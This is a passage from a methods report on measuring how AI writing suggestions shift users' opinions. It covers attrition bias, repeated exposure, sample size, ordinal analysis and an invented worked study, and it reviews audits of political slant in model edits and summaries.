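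The shape of the curve is also an assumption. If some people lose the shift in a day and others over several months, the average shift will fall quickly and then slowly. Over a few weeks, part of the shift can seem permanent even if everyone eventually returns to their old opinion.

The studies of political conversations suggest a slowdown of this kind. One month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect was left. If it had kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten. The later study found that 14% remained, and even the low end of its confidence interval was about 3%. Either part of the effect lasts or the fading slows down. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different AI models and issues.

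### People who do not return

Coppock and colleagues paid participants a dollar per survey and got 84% of them back after 10 days and 69% after 30. Hackenburg and colleagues also got back about 69% of participants (2,782 of 4,055) in their experiments on political attitudes, after a median of 10 months.

If the suggestions don't affect who returns, dropout mainly makes the estimate less precise and limits the range of people it applies to. If they do, it can create a false shift. Suppose that suggestions in favour of standardized tests change nobody's opinion. Half of each group supports the tests, with an average answer of 4, and half opposes them, with an average of 2. In the control group, 80% of both halves return, so the average stays at 3.0. In the group with suggestions, 80% of the supporters return but only 60% of the opponents, who found the tool annoying. The people who return then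 average:

(0.40 × 4 + 0.30 × 2) / 0.70 = 3.14

Researchers would find a lasting shift of 0.14 points that does not exist. This false shift is larger than the lasting part of the shift in the decay curve example.

Comparing return rates between groups is a useful first check. In the experiment by Coppock and colleagues, between 82% and 87% of each group returned after 10 days, a spread that could be due to chance. But groups with equal return rates can still lose different kinds of people. Small studies can also miss large differences in who drops out. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 47 of 53 participants returned after about two weeks and that dropping out was not significantly related to gender. With six dropouts, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship.

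Reweighting by baseline opinion can correct for this, as it can for non-accepters. In the example, each returning opponent in the group with suggestions would be weighted by 1/0.60 and each returning supporter by 1/0.80, which brings the average back to 3.0. The baseline again has to capture whatever affects both who leaves and how they would have answered.

Researchers can also fill in the missing answers with a pessimistic guess. Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% of participants who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original level of belief in a conspiracy theory, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. This test is demanding but not the worst case, because some of those people might have come to believe the theory more strongly than before.

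Trimming bounds require fewer assumptions about the missing answers. In the example, 80% of the control group and 70% of the group with suggestions return, so researchers would trim an eighth of the returning controls, first from the top and then from the bottom. If 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of the returning controls answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their average could then be anywhere from 2.74 to 3.26. (The method assumes that the suggestions put some people off returning and didn't encourage anyone to return.)

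That range is about half a point wide, probably far wider than any lasting shift, so it is better to prevent dropout than to correct for it. Researchers can, for example, pay more for the last survey than for the first. Correction works better when the effect is larger or the groups return at similar rates. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage remained under both reweighting and bounds.

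Researchers should also calculate the immediate shift for just the people who returned, as that study did. If they compare the immediate shift among all participants with the later shift among those who returned, they could mistake a change in who answered for a fading of the shift.

### Repeated exposure

Jakesch and colleagues think a single-session experiment may underestimate the influence of writing tools, because people use them regularly. That depends on whether the opinion shifts from separate sessions add up.

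To test this, researchers could have everyone write once a week for four weeks and answer the opinion question a week after the last session. One group gets neutral suggestions every time. The others get slanted suggestions in the first week only, in the last week only, or in all four weeks, and neutral ones otherwise. If each session has the effect described by the decay curve, and the effects simply add up, the result would be:

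| Weeks with slanted suggestions | Final shift, compared with neutral suggestions |
|---|---|
| First week only | 0.105 |
| Last week only | 0.21 |
| All four weeks | 0.57 |

The 0.57 is the sum of the effects remaining from the four sessions (0.105 + 0.115 + 0.141 + 0.210). Comparing people who saw slanted suggestions only in the first week with people who saw them only in the last week shows how much the effect fades.

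The shift might instead level off. If each session only reminds writers of arguments they have already seen, people with four slanted sessions would end up near 0.21, the same as people with one slanted session in the last week. If they notice the slant after a few weeks and start to resist it, their shift could be smaller than 0.21 or negative. A smaller shift could also mean they had stopped reading the grey text. Logs can't rule this out, but asking people at the end which arguments they recognise would help.

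*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations between people and AI models, is a useful precedent for scheduling repeated measurements. Each participant discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, over four weeks, and the researchers measured persuasion in every session. Measuring every time shows how opinions develop, but it also gives people repeated chances to notice and defend their earlier answers. An autocomplete experiment should therefore ask a random part of each group the opinion question only at the end.

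Researchers should assign each person a full schedule at the start, setting which sessions will show slanted suggestions. If they instead randomize before every session, they can compare the same person's answers with and without the slant, but earlier sessions may still be affecting those answers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows this problem in simulations where people come to rely on an algorithm too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. Even these simple changes biased the results when the researchers randomized each decision separately, and in some cases the bias grew as the experiment got longer.

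Another group should write without any AI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people repeatedly asked personalised or non-personalised AI models for relationship advice, and many of the effects appeared with both kinds of model. The study suggests that repeated exposure may be an important cause. But if everyone in an experiment uses an AI, changes they all share could also come from the passage of time or from answering the same questions again.

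Repeated sessions also give people more chances to drop out. If 5% leave after each of four sessions, about 81% remain for the final survey. People who dislike the suggestions are probably the most likely to leave, so the remaining group could seem more persuaded every week even if nobody's opinion changed. Researchers should invite everyone to the final survey, including people who missed some writing sessions.

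## Sample size, analysis and a complete worked study

Researchers can report a shift in opinion in points on the answer scale, as an effect size d, or as a change in the share of people who hold a view. The same result can seem large in one unit and small in another. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good for society by ten percentage points. They also report this shift as d = 0.22, which counts as a small effect.

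The change in the percentage of people who support a policy depends on how many were close to the line between opposing and supporting it. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and the suggestions move everyone 0.2 standard deviations towards support. If 50% of people supported the policy beforehand, 58% will support it afterwards. If only 5% supported it, the same shift raises support to 7.4%.

The ten percentage points also don't mean that one person in ten changed sides. About a third of the control group was undecided, so some people probably moved from "undecided" to "good". More than ten in a hundred may have moved if others went the opposite way. A baseline shows who switched, but people also switch without seeing any suggestions. In the surveys by Jordan and colleagues, 30% of people, treated and untreated combined, gave a different answer when asked the same question again a few minutes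 later. Researchers have to subtract the switching in the control group before they attribute any to the assistant.

Scale points are the easiest unit to picture, but the size of a point depends on the scale. To calculate d, researchers should divide the shift in points by the standard deviation of the answers themselves. Some divide by the standard deviation that remains after adjusting for a baseline, which can turn d = 0.2 into 0.28 for the same shift in opinion. It is safest to report both the shift in points and the standard deviation of the answers, so that readers can calculate d themselves.

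### Treating five answers as numbers

Averaging answers from 1 to 5 assumes that the steps between answers are equal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, give three reasons why such averages can mislead. The steps may differ in size, since going from "completely disagree" to "moderately disagree" may be a smaller change of mind than going from "moderately disagree" to "moderately agree". Answers may also pile up at one end, and the groups being compared may differ in how widely their underlying opinions spread.

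The last two problems can together produce a false shift. In this invented example, the average underlying opinion is the same in both groups, but it is spread 1.5 times as widely among people who saw suggestions:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 2.3% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 34.1% | 50.0% | 4.25 |
| Suggestions | 9.1% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 24.8% | 50.0% | 4.00 |

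The suggestions raised some people's opinions and lowered others'. Many of those whose opinions rose had already answered 5, the top of the scale, so their answers could not rise. The average therefore reflects mostly the downward shifts and falls by a quarter of a point.

An ordinal model avoids the assumption of equal steps. The version that Bürkner and Vuorre recommend for most opinion questions is the cumulative model, which assumes that each person has a position on a continuous scale and that cut points divide this scale into the available answers:

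Pr(answer = k) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

Here τₖ is the cut point between answers k and k + 1, η is the average position of people in a group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With cut points at −1 and 1 and η = 0, the answer between them has a probability of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, and 16% of people answer higher. If suggestions raise η to 0.2, the share who answer higher becomes 21%. Researchers estimate the cut points from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced. The basic model gives every group the same spread, so an analysis of the table above would need a version that lets the spread differ.

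An ordinal model is the better choice when answers crowd one end of the scale, as they might on the death penalty, when there are only three options, or when the groups differ in spread. If answers cluster around the middle and the spreads are similar, the two methods will usually agree, and a difference in points is much easier to explain. A reasonable plan is to make the average the main result and to run the ordinal model as a check. (Averaging several questions about the issue does not make the problems go away, as Bürkner and Vuorre point out.)

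### How many people a study needs

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Suppose two groups have n people each, and the answers have standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of σ√(2/n). By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push the estimate below the line half the time. To clear the line 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Measured in standard deviations, that gives

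d = 2.80 × √(2/n)

n per group = 2 × 2.80² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people.

Detecting an interaction takes even more people. In a two-by-two design, the interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the chance error of four averages instead of two, and the formula becomes 31.4 / d² people per cell.

| True effect (d) | Two groups, per group | Interaction, per cell | Two groups, with baseline | Interaction, with baseline |
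|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 785 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

Detecting an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations takes 3,140 people in each of four cells, or more than 12,500 in all. Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that a study with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. The interaction estimates that reach significance in such a study are, on average, more than three times the true size.

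The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.7 between the baseline and the final answer. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) shows that adjusting for a baseline with correlation r multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², which is 0.51 when r = 0.7. Subtracting the baseline from the final answer is less efficient, because it multiplies the sample by 2 − 2r, or 0.60 here. When r is below 0.5, subtraction requires a larger sample than ignoring the baseline.

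These savings are smaller if people answer the baseline question in the same session. Jordan and colleagues found that this shrinks effects by about 20%. Offsetting that takes 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many people, which raises the required sample from 51% to 80% of the size needed without a baseline. A baseline from three weeks earlier with a correlation of only 0.6 would bring the sample down to 64%, so it could reduce the sample more despite being the weaker predictor, provided that it doesn't also shrink the effect.

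### Why small pilots mislead

All these formulas need a guess at the true effect. Jakesch and colleagues took theirs from pilot studies, which is common practice. Liu and Yamamoto examined 580 studies preregistered in 2024 with some discussion of sample size in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (2026). In 84, the researchers based the expected effect on a pilot or an earlier study, and in another 246 they did not say where it came from.

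A pilot is usually far too small to provide a reliable effect size for planning a study. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2 and a pilot has 50 people per group. The standard error of its estimate is also 0.2, so about one pilot in four will produce an estimate above 0.33. Researchers who rely on such an estimate will recruit 140 people per group or fewer, which gives them less than a 40% chance of detecting the real effect. Another quarter of pilots will produce an estimate below 0.07, and those researchers will either plan for several thousand people per group or give up. Liu and Yamamoto show that the calculated sample sizes are biased even when the pilot's estimate is right on average, and that standard corrections don't fix this bias.

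In practice, a pilot's estimate of the effect is usually too high on average, because researchers tend to continue after an encouraging pilot and drop the idea after a discouraging one. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. Published estimates tend to be too high as well. Simonsohn (2013) explains in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* that journals favour significant results, and that studies are more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated the effect. Anyone who plans a study around the 0.45-point shift in the standardized-testing experiment should expect the true value to be somewhat lower.

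A study of exposure alone needs to assume an even smaller effect. The published shifts come from people who could accept suggestions, so exposure accounts for only part of each shift, unless accepting text weakens it. With about 500 people per group, the 2023 experiment had nearly a 90% chance of detecting a total shift of d = 0.2. If exposure accounts for half of that shift, an experiment of the same size that showed suggestions but didn't let people accept them would have had about a 35% chance of detecting the remaining d = 0.1.

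Liu and Yamamoto advise researchers to choose a sample size that could detect the smallest effect that would matter. For exposure to suggestions, this is better than guessing the size of the effect, which nobody has measured.

### A worked study: the design

The following study and all its numbers are invented.

The researchers want to know whether seeing suggestions is enough to shift opinions. They decide that the smallest shift worth detecting is an average of 0.10 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in ten moving a single step. They draw eight policy questions at random from a list of 40 that have reasonable arguments on both sides. In a general survey, every participant rates a statement about each of the eight, such as "Standardized tests do more good than harm".

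Three weeks later, people come back for what looks like a test of a writing tool. The software randomly assigns each person one topic and one of five groups. Two groups see suggestions they cannot accept, from an assistant that supports the statement in one group and opposes it in the other. Two more groups have the same assistants but can accept suggestions with the Tab key. The last group sees no suggestions. After writing and answering unrelated questions for a few minutes, people rate the statement again. Four weeks later, they receive another general survey.

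Comparing two assistants with opposite slants greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If each display-only assistant moves opinions 0.10 points towards its own side, the two groups end up 0.20 points apart. With a standard deviation of 1.2, that difference is 0.167 standard deviations. The formula then gives 565 people per group, or 288 after adjusting for a baseline measure that correlates 0.7 with the outcome. Comparing one assistant with the group that saw no suggestions would take four times as many people per group.

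The researchers also want to be able to detect an increase of 0.10 points in each assistant's effect when the Tab key works. That is an interaction of 0.20 points, and detecting it requires 577 people per cell. They settle on 600 per group, or 3,000 in all. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter from an online textbook, lists a desired accuracy as another acceptable basis for choosing a sample size. This plan would be justified on that basis too, since 600 per group gives the exposure effect a margin of error of just under 0.05 points.

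### The regression and its coefficients

After adjustment for the baseline, the invented averages are:

| | Suggestions for the statement | Suggestions against it |
|---|---|---|
| Display only | 3.11 | 2.91 |
| Tab key works | 3.24 | 2.80 |

The group without suggestions averages 3.00. A single regression summarises all five groups:

answer = topic + β₁ slant + β₂ (slant × key) + β₃ shown + β₄ (shown × key) + γ baseline + error

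"Slant" is +1 for suggestions that support the statement, −1 for suggestions that oppose it and 0 for no suggestions. "Shown" is 1 for anyone who saw suggestions and 0 otherwise. "Key" is 1 if Tab works and 0 if it doesn't. "Topic" is a separate starting level for each of the eight issues.

| Coefficient | What it means | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | Exposure effect: how far a display-only assistant moves opinions towards its side | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
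| β₂ | How much further it moves them when people can accept text | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| β₃ | Movement towards the statement in the display-only groups, whatever the slant | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| β₄ | How much a working key changes that common movement | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 |
| γ | Difference in final answers between people one point apart at baseline | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The exposure effect is half the gap between the two display-only groups:

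β₁ = (3.11 − 2.91) / 2 = 0.10

To find its interval, the researchers first remove the variation that the baseline explains. This leaves a standard deviation of 1.2 × √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.857. The gap has a standard error of 0.857 × √(2/600) = 0.049, and half the gap has a standard error of 0.025. The interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or about 0.05 to 0.15.

Just seeing suggestions shifted opinions in this study by 0.10 points (d = 0.08). On an evenly divided issue, that would raise support from 50% to about 53%. An ordinary assistant shifted opinions by (3.24 − 2.80) / 2 = 0.22 points, and exposure accounts for a little under half of this if disabling the key has no side effects of its own. β₃ and β₄ were small, so there was no sign that grey text pushed answers up or down regardless of its content, or that one slant worked better than the other.

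The meaning of β₁ depends on how the key is coded. With a disabled key coded as 0, β₁ is the assistant's effect on people who could not accept suggestions. If the researchers had coded the key as −½ and +½, as Gelman does for designs where neither condition is the natural starting point, the same data would give β₁ = 0.16, the average effect of the two kinds of assistant. Reporting that average as the exposure effect would overstate the exposure effect by 60%.

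The analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, including people who retyped suggestions by hand and people who ignored them.

### Eight topics

The interval of 0.05 to 0.15 describes only these eight topics and does not account for the possibility that another eight would have given a different average. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, propose drawing topics at random and running the same experiment on each, so that researchers can estimate the effect on a typical topic. Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *The Limits of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculate that in a representative case, the interval from a single-topic study may be only half as wide as it should be to cover the effect on a typical topic.

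Suppose the exposure effects for the eight topics are 0.22, 0.18, 0.14, 0.12, 0.09, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.03. They average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.083. If the researchers treat the topics as a sample from the longer list of 40, the average has a standard error of 0.083/√8 = 0.029. With so few topics, they have to multiply the standard error by 2.36 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval becomes 0.03 to 0.17. This is the interval to quote for claims about policy issues in general, or at least about the 40 on the list.

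Each topic has only 75 people per group, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so chance alone would produce most of the spread among the eight estimates. The estimate of −0.03 for one topic is therefore weak evidence that suggestions backfired there. If suggestions had no effect on any topic, testing the eight topics separately would still produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

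### Opposing shifts that cancel

An average of 0.10 can contain movements in both directions. The baseline lets the researchers look for them, by splitting people according to whether they started on the assistant's side:

| Starting opinion | Share of people | Shift towards the assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the assistant | 40% | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Undecided | 20% | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
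| Disagreed with the assistant | 40% | −0.12 | −0.23 to −0.01 |

The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.10, the same as before, but here people who disagreed with the assistant moved away from its position. If they had moved by −0.37 instead of −0.12, the overall average would have been zero, and a study without a baseline would have found no shift.

This table requires the group without suggestions. Among people who initially opposed the statement, one display-only group saw an assistant they disagreed with and the other saw one they agreed with. The difference between those groups combines the reactions to both assistants. To separate the reactions, the researchers compare each group with people who held the same opinion at baseline and saw no suggestions.

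Some opposing shifts are unrelated to people's starting opinions. For example, on both sides of the issue, half of the writers might find the suggestions helpful and half might find them irritating. Researchers can detect such shifts by checking whether individual changes in opinion vary more in the exposed groups. Jordan and colleagues did this in an experiment where some people learned which party supports a policy on prescription drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, this information raised the standard deviation of people's changes by 0.058 among strong partisans and by 0.031 among independents who lean towards a party.

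In the worked study, changes in the answers of people without suggestions have a standard deviation of 0.93 points. If suggestions moved a random half of people up by 0.5 points and the other half down by 0.5, the average change would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise to 1.06. With 600 people per group, the researchers would very probably detect that increase. If the shifts were 0.3 points each way, the standard deviation would rise only to 0.98, and the researchers could easily miss it.

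### The delayed survey and claims of no effect

Four weeks later, 70% of each group returns for another survey, leaving 420 people per group. The exposure effect is now 0.03 points. If the baseline predicts these answers as accurately as it predicted the earlier ones, the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.09.

The effect is not statistically significant, but the researchers can't say that it has disappeared, since the lasting shift could still be 0.09 points, almost as large as the immediate one. They also can't conclude that the effect faded just because the first result was significant and the second wasn't. They would have to test the change itself, which is 0.07 points with a margin of error of up to 0.08.

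An equivalence test addresses the claim of no effect directly. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the procedure. Researchers choose an upper and a lower bound based on the smallest effect they care about, then run two one-sided tests to check whether the effect is above the lower bound and below the upper bound. If both tests are significant, they can reject any effect at least as large as the bounds. Checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds gives the same answer.

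Before collecting any data, the researchers had chosen 0.10 points as the smallest shift they cared about. The 90% interval is 0.03 ± 1.645 × 0.030, or −0.02 to 0.08. This lies between −0.10 and 0.10, so they can conclude that any shift remaining after four weeks is smaller than 0.10 points. With bounds of ±0.05 the test would have failed, so the conclusion depends on how well the bounds are justified. Researchers who choose them after seeing the interval can make them wide enough to call almost any shift negligible.

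Equivalence tests need large samples too. For a test to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, the standard error must be no more than about a third of the bound. A study with 50 people per group would almost never pass with bounds of 0.10, and it shouldn't, because it is too small to show that an effect is absent.

### What to fix in advance

This study has five groups, eight topics, two surveys and three starting opinions, so the researchers could pick out a striking result even if the suggestions had no effect. Gelman warns that interactions in particular let researchers claim success when they don't find a main effect. Publishing the analysis plan before collecting data (preregistration) limits this freedom.

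The plan should name one main result, here β₁ in the first survey, and state the regression, the coding of its variables, the smallest effect of interest, the rules for excluding people and the split by starting opinion. Borm and colleagues stress that researchers must choose beforehand which variables to adjust for, because choosing them after looking at the data can produce spurious results. The researchers can still run other analyses, as long as they say which ones they had not planned.

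### What a report should contain

For other people to judge such a study, the report needs to include:

- the number of people assigned to each group, and how many finished each survey
- the exact wording and position of the opinion question, and the percentage who chose each answer in each group, before and after writing
- the standard deviation of the answers, so that readers can convert points to d
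- the main effect in points with its interval, for everyone assigned to see suggestions
- separate results for display-only suggestions and for an ordinary assistant
- the number of non-accepters, their baseline opinions and, if the report makes any claim about them, the comparison behind it
- how many suggestions people saw, how long these stayed on screen, and how many people accepted or retyped
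- the share of suggestions that took the intended side, split by the writer's starting opinion
- how the researchers chose the topics, and the result for each one
- the reasoning behind the sample size, including the source of any assumed effect
- for a claim of no effect, the bounds and the reason for them, which *Negligible Effect Testing (Equivalence Testing)* also recommends, along with the estimate and its interval
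- the preregistered plan and every departure from it
- the data, the analysis code, the instructions given to the model and the suggestions that people saw

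## How far the results carry over to everyday writing tools

Nobody seems to have measured how much the suggestions in Gmail, Outlook or Word change their users' opinions. The experiments used assistants that researchers had built for the purpose. Most of the differences between those assistants and ordinary tools probably make the measured shift larger than the shift in everyday use.

### Differences between the experiments and ordinary use

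| | Experiments | Everyday tools | Probable effect on the measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | Deliberate and strong | Unplanned and usually weaker | Enlarges it |
| Model | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Newer models | Unclear |
| Suggestions | About 24 words, or two sentences | Often a few words | Enlarges it |
| Topic | A public issue that researchers assigned | Whatever the writer needs to write about | Enlarges it |
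| Writers | Paid online participants | People writing for their own purposes | Probably enlarges it |
| Duration | One session | Months or years | Shrinks it if shifts add up, enlarges it if they fade |

Jakesch and colleagues expect most deployed tools to express less definite views than their own assistants. Bhat and colleagues call their slanted assistant an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to observe. They add that the makers of most autocomplete products claim to avoid overt political content, though any assistant still shows the writer some examples and arguments and leaves out others. A weaker slant should produce a smaller shift, but the shift may not shrink in proportion to the slant. No autocomplete experiment seems to have compared a strong slant with a mild one.

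The effect of newer models is harder to predict. They write better, so their suggestions may be more persuasive than GPT-3's, but they don't necessarily stay closer to what the writer means. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote arguments on 112 debate topics for assigned positions ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Each model then read its own arguments and picked the position each one expressed. With default settings, no model picked the assigned position more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 69% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 only 59%. GPT-5.4 reached 77.5% when it was told to check its work and reasoned more before each answer. Autocomplete has to respond within a second or so, which leaves little time for the extra checking and reasoning.

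The experiments used long suggestions, so they probably overstate the effect of tools that only complete a phrase. Jakesch and colleagues think results may differ for keyboards that suggest single words and for email assistants that handle entire correspondences. An assistant that writes whole emails may well influence people more, but someone who receives a complete draft is no longer seeing suggestions and typing something else instead.

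An assigned topic guarantees that everyone sees suggestions about a public issue, whereas much everyday writing is about meetings and deliveries. It may also make people write about unfamiliar issues. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found mixed evidence that unfamiliarity makes people easier to influence. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on health issues, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the position they stressed. Those that stressed benefits had more effect on people who were less familiar with the issue, but those that stressed harms showed no such pattern.

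Paid participants have a reason to accept text quickly, but the novelty of the assistant may matter more for suggestions they don't accept. The page in the 2023 experiment included instructions for using the assistant, and the researchers excluded the 8% of people who failed an attention check. Participants therefore probably read more of the grey suggested text than someone who has typed past it every day for years.

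A single writing session could understate the effect of daily use, but a survey soon after writing may overstate the shift in opinion that would remain a week later.

### Slant without instructions

Everyday suggestions can move average opinion in one direction only if they lean that way by default. Some of the most direct evidence that models do lean comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave nine models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. They told the models to improve a social media post or turn an argument into one, while preserving the original voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that already had labels.

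For the task of improving posts, the researchers used up to 200 posts from each side of a topic and kept only the rewrites that stayed on the author's side. Google's Gemma 3 moved the average towards "in favour" on every topic in a set of Twitter posts except atheism. Making every post more forceful would not have had this effect, because supporters' scores would have risen and opponents' scores would have fallen, leaving an average change near zero. Other models showed broadly similar patterns. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, the edits favoured positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against others, including atheism and the death penalty.

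The opinions that models expressed directly were a poor predictor of the bias in their edits, with a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, for example, the models wrote favourably when asked for a statement, but their edits tended to move posts against it.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The edits shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, which the researchers describe as towards support for the cars. The models could alter an argument even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", which Claude Haiku changed to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", although the sentence still concluded that America was not ready.

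The same paper describes a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than in the control group. But the 27 heavy users chose to rely on it. People without a firm view may be more willing to let the model write for them and also more likely to produce a neutral essay, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing people who did not accept suggestions with controls.

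AI writing can also exaggerate the view a person already holds. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 UK adults each wrote a paragraph on each of three political propositions from a list of 100. For each proposition, an AI model wrote another paragraph from the person's rating, notes or full text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers preferred the AI version in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%. In about half of the cases where they chose the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. When AI had helped, readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales.

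Liu, Bien and colleagues found a similar exaggeration. When GPT-5.4 had to argue for plain agreement, the second reading recovered that position only 15% of the time, but it almost always recovered strong agreement. If autocomplete also exaggerates writers' positions, it could push supporters and opponents further apart without changing the average opinion. That seems quite possible, because a half-finished sentence often shows which side the writer is on.

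Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, measured how an unplanned slant affects people's opinions. Their 1,912 American participants read about the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, with its default framing, a deliberately liberal one or a deliberately conservative one. Everyone then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

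People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and people who read the default summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.10 points (d = 0.14). The deliberately liberal summaries moved opinions by 0.21 points, so the default slant had about half the effect of a deliberate one if Wikipedia is treated as neutral. It had about a third of the effect if the neutral point is instead the midpoint between the liberal and conservative summaries. Both figures are useful for judging everyday tools, but they come from two events and one model.

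None of these studies isolates the effect of inline suggestions that people see but do not use. Röttger and colleagues did not measure whether the writers' opinions changed, and participants in the history experiment read complete summaries without writing anything. The studies make it plausible that ordinary suggestions lean one way on some issues, and that this lean can shift readers' opinions slightly.

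### Audits of current tools

No published audit seems to have measured the political slant of inline suggestions in a major email program or word processor. The closest audits cover tools that explain or summarise other people's writing.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested "Explain this post", an X feature that uses the model Grok to add context to posts. They ran the feature's published instructions five times on each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok produced three claims per run, or 1,170 in all. Of the claims about posts supporting abortion rights, 35% backed the post, compared with more than half for posts opposing abortion rights. The researchers estimate the gap at 24 percentage points, with an interval from 9 to 38.

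The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time. A single guideline, which asked for "challenging mainstream narratives" among other things, accounted for most of the gap, and without it the remaining bias was not statistically significant. A company can therefore change a tool's slant for all its users by editing one line. Gemma's edits had moved posts on the same subject in the opposite direction, so one product's slant is a poor guide to another's.

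AI tools can also make text less slanted. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of news summaries, reports that on every topic the summaries removed political bias more often than they introduced it. But they neutralised articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles critical of Republicans. A tool can therefore reduce bias overall and still favour one side.

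To audit autocomplete, researchers could type a fixed set of half-finished sentences on contested issues into the live tool, with equal numbers from each side. They would record how often a suggestion appears and which side it favors. Both matter because a tool that rarely suggests anything about abortion can't have much influence on the issue, however strongly its few suggestions lean. Researchers would also need to repeat the audit as products change. LinkedIn's tool for improving posts was one of the features Tsirtsis and colleagues had in mind when they designed their editing task. The company discontinued it after more than two years of use, shortly after they submitted their paper.

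They also argue that EU law probably does not require companies to prevent this kind of slant. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, but an email program or word processor may not count as one of these platforms.

### A rough population estimate

A simple calculation shows which of the unknowns matter most:

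average shift = share of people exposed × net slant × shift under full slant × share of the shift that persists

Net slant is the share of suggestions that favour one side minus the share that favour the other. If 35% of suggestions support a policy, 15% oppose it and the rest take no side, the net slant is 0.2. Suppose that 30% of people write about the policy with such a tool. Suppose also that suggestions which all took one side would shift these people by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and that a quarter of the shift persists. Then:

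0.30 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.006 points

If every suggestion took the same side and the whole shift persisted, the result would be 20 times as large:

0.30 × 1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.12 points

If opinions have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the public is evenly divided, a shift of 0.006 points would raise support from 50% to about 50.2%, and a shift of 0.12 points would raise it to 54%. In a country with 100 million adults, that is about 200,000 more supporters in the first case and 4 million in the second.

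Only one of the four inputs, the 0.4, is close to a measured value, which is the 0.45-point shift in the standardized-testing experiment. The share that persists is a guess between the low and high figures from studies of political conversations, and the other two inputs are little more than placeholders.

The formula also assumes that the shift is proportional to the slant, so that a fifth of the slant produces a fifth of the shift. Changing this or another assumption can move the estimate of 0.006 a long way:

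| Changed assumption | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| A net slant of 0.2 already produces half of the full shift | 0.015 |
| The 0.4-point shift came from an assistant with a net slant of 0.6 | 0.010 |
| Only the effect of seeing suggestions counts, and it is half of the total | 0.003 |
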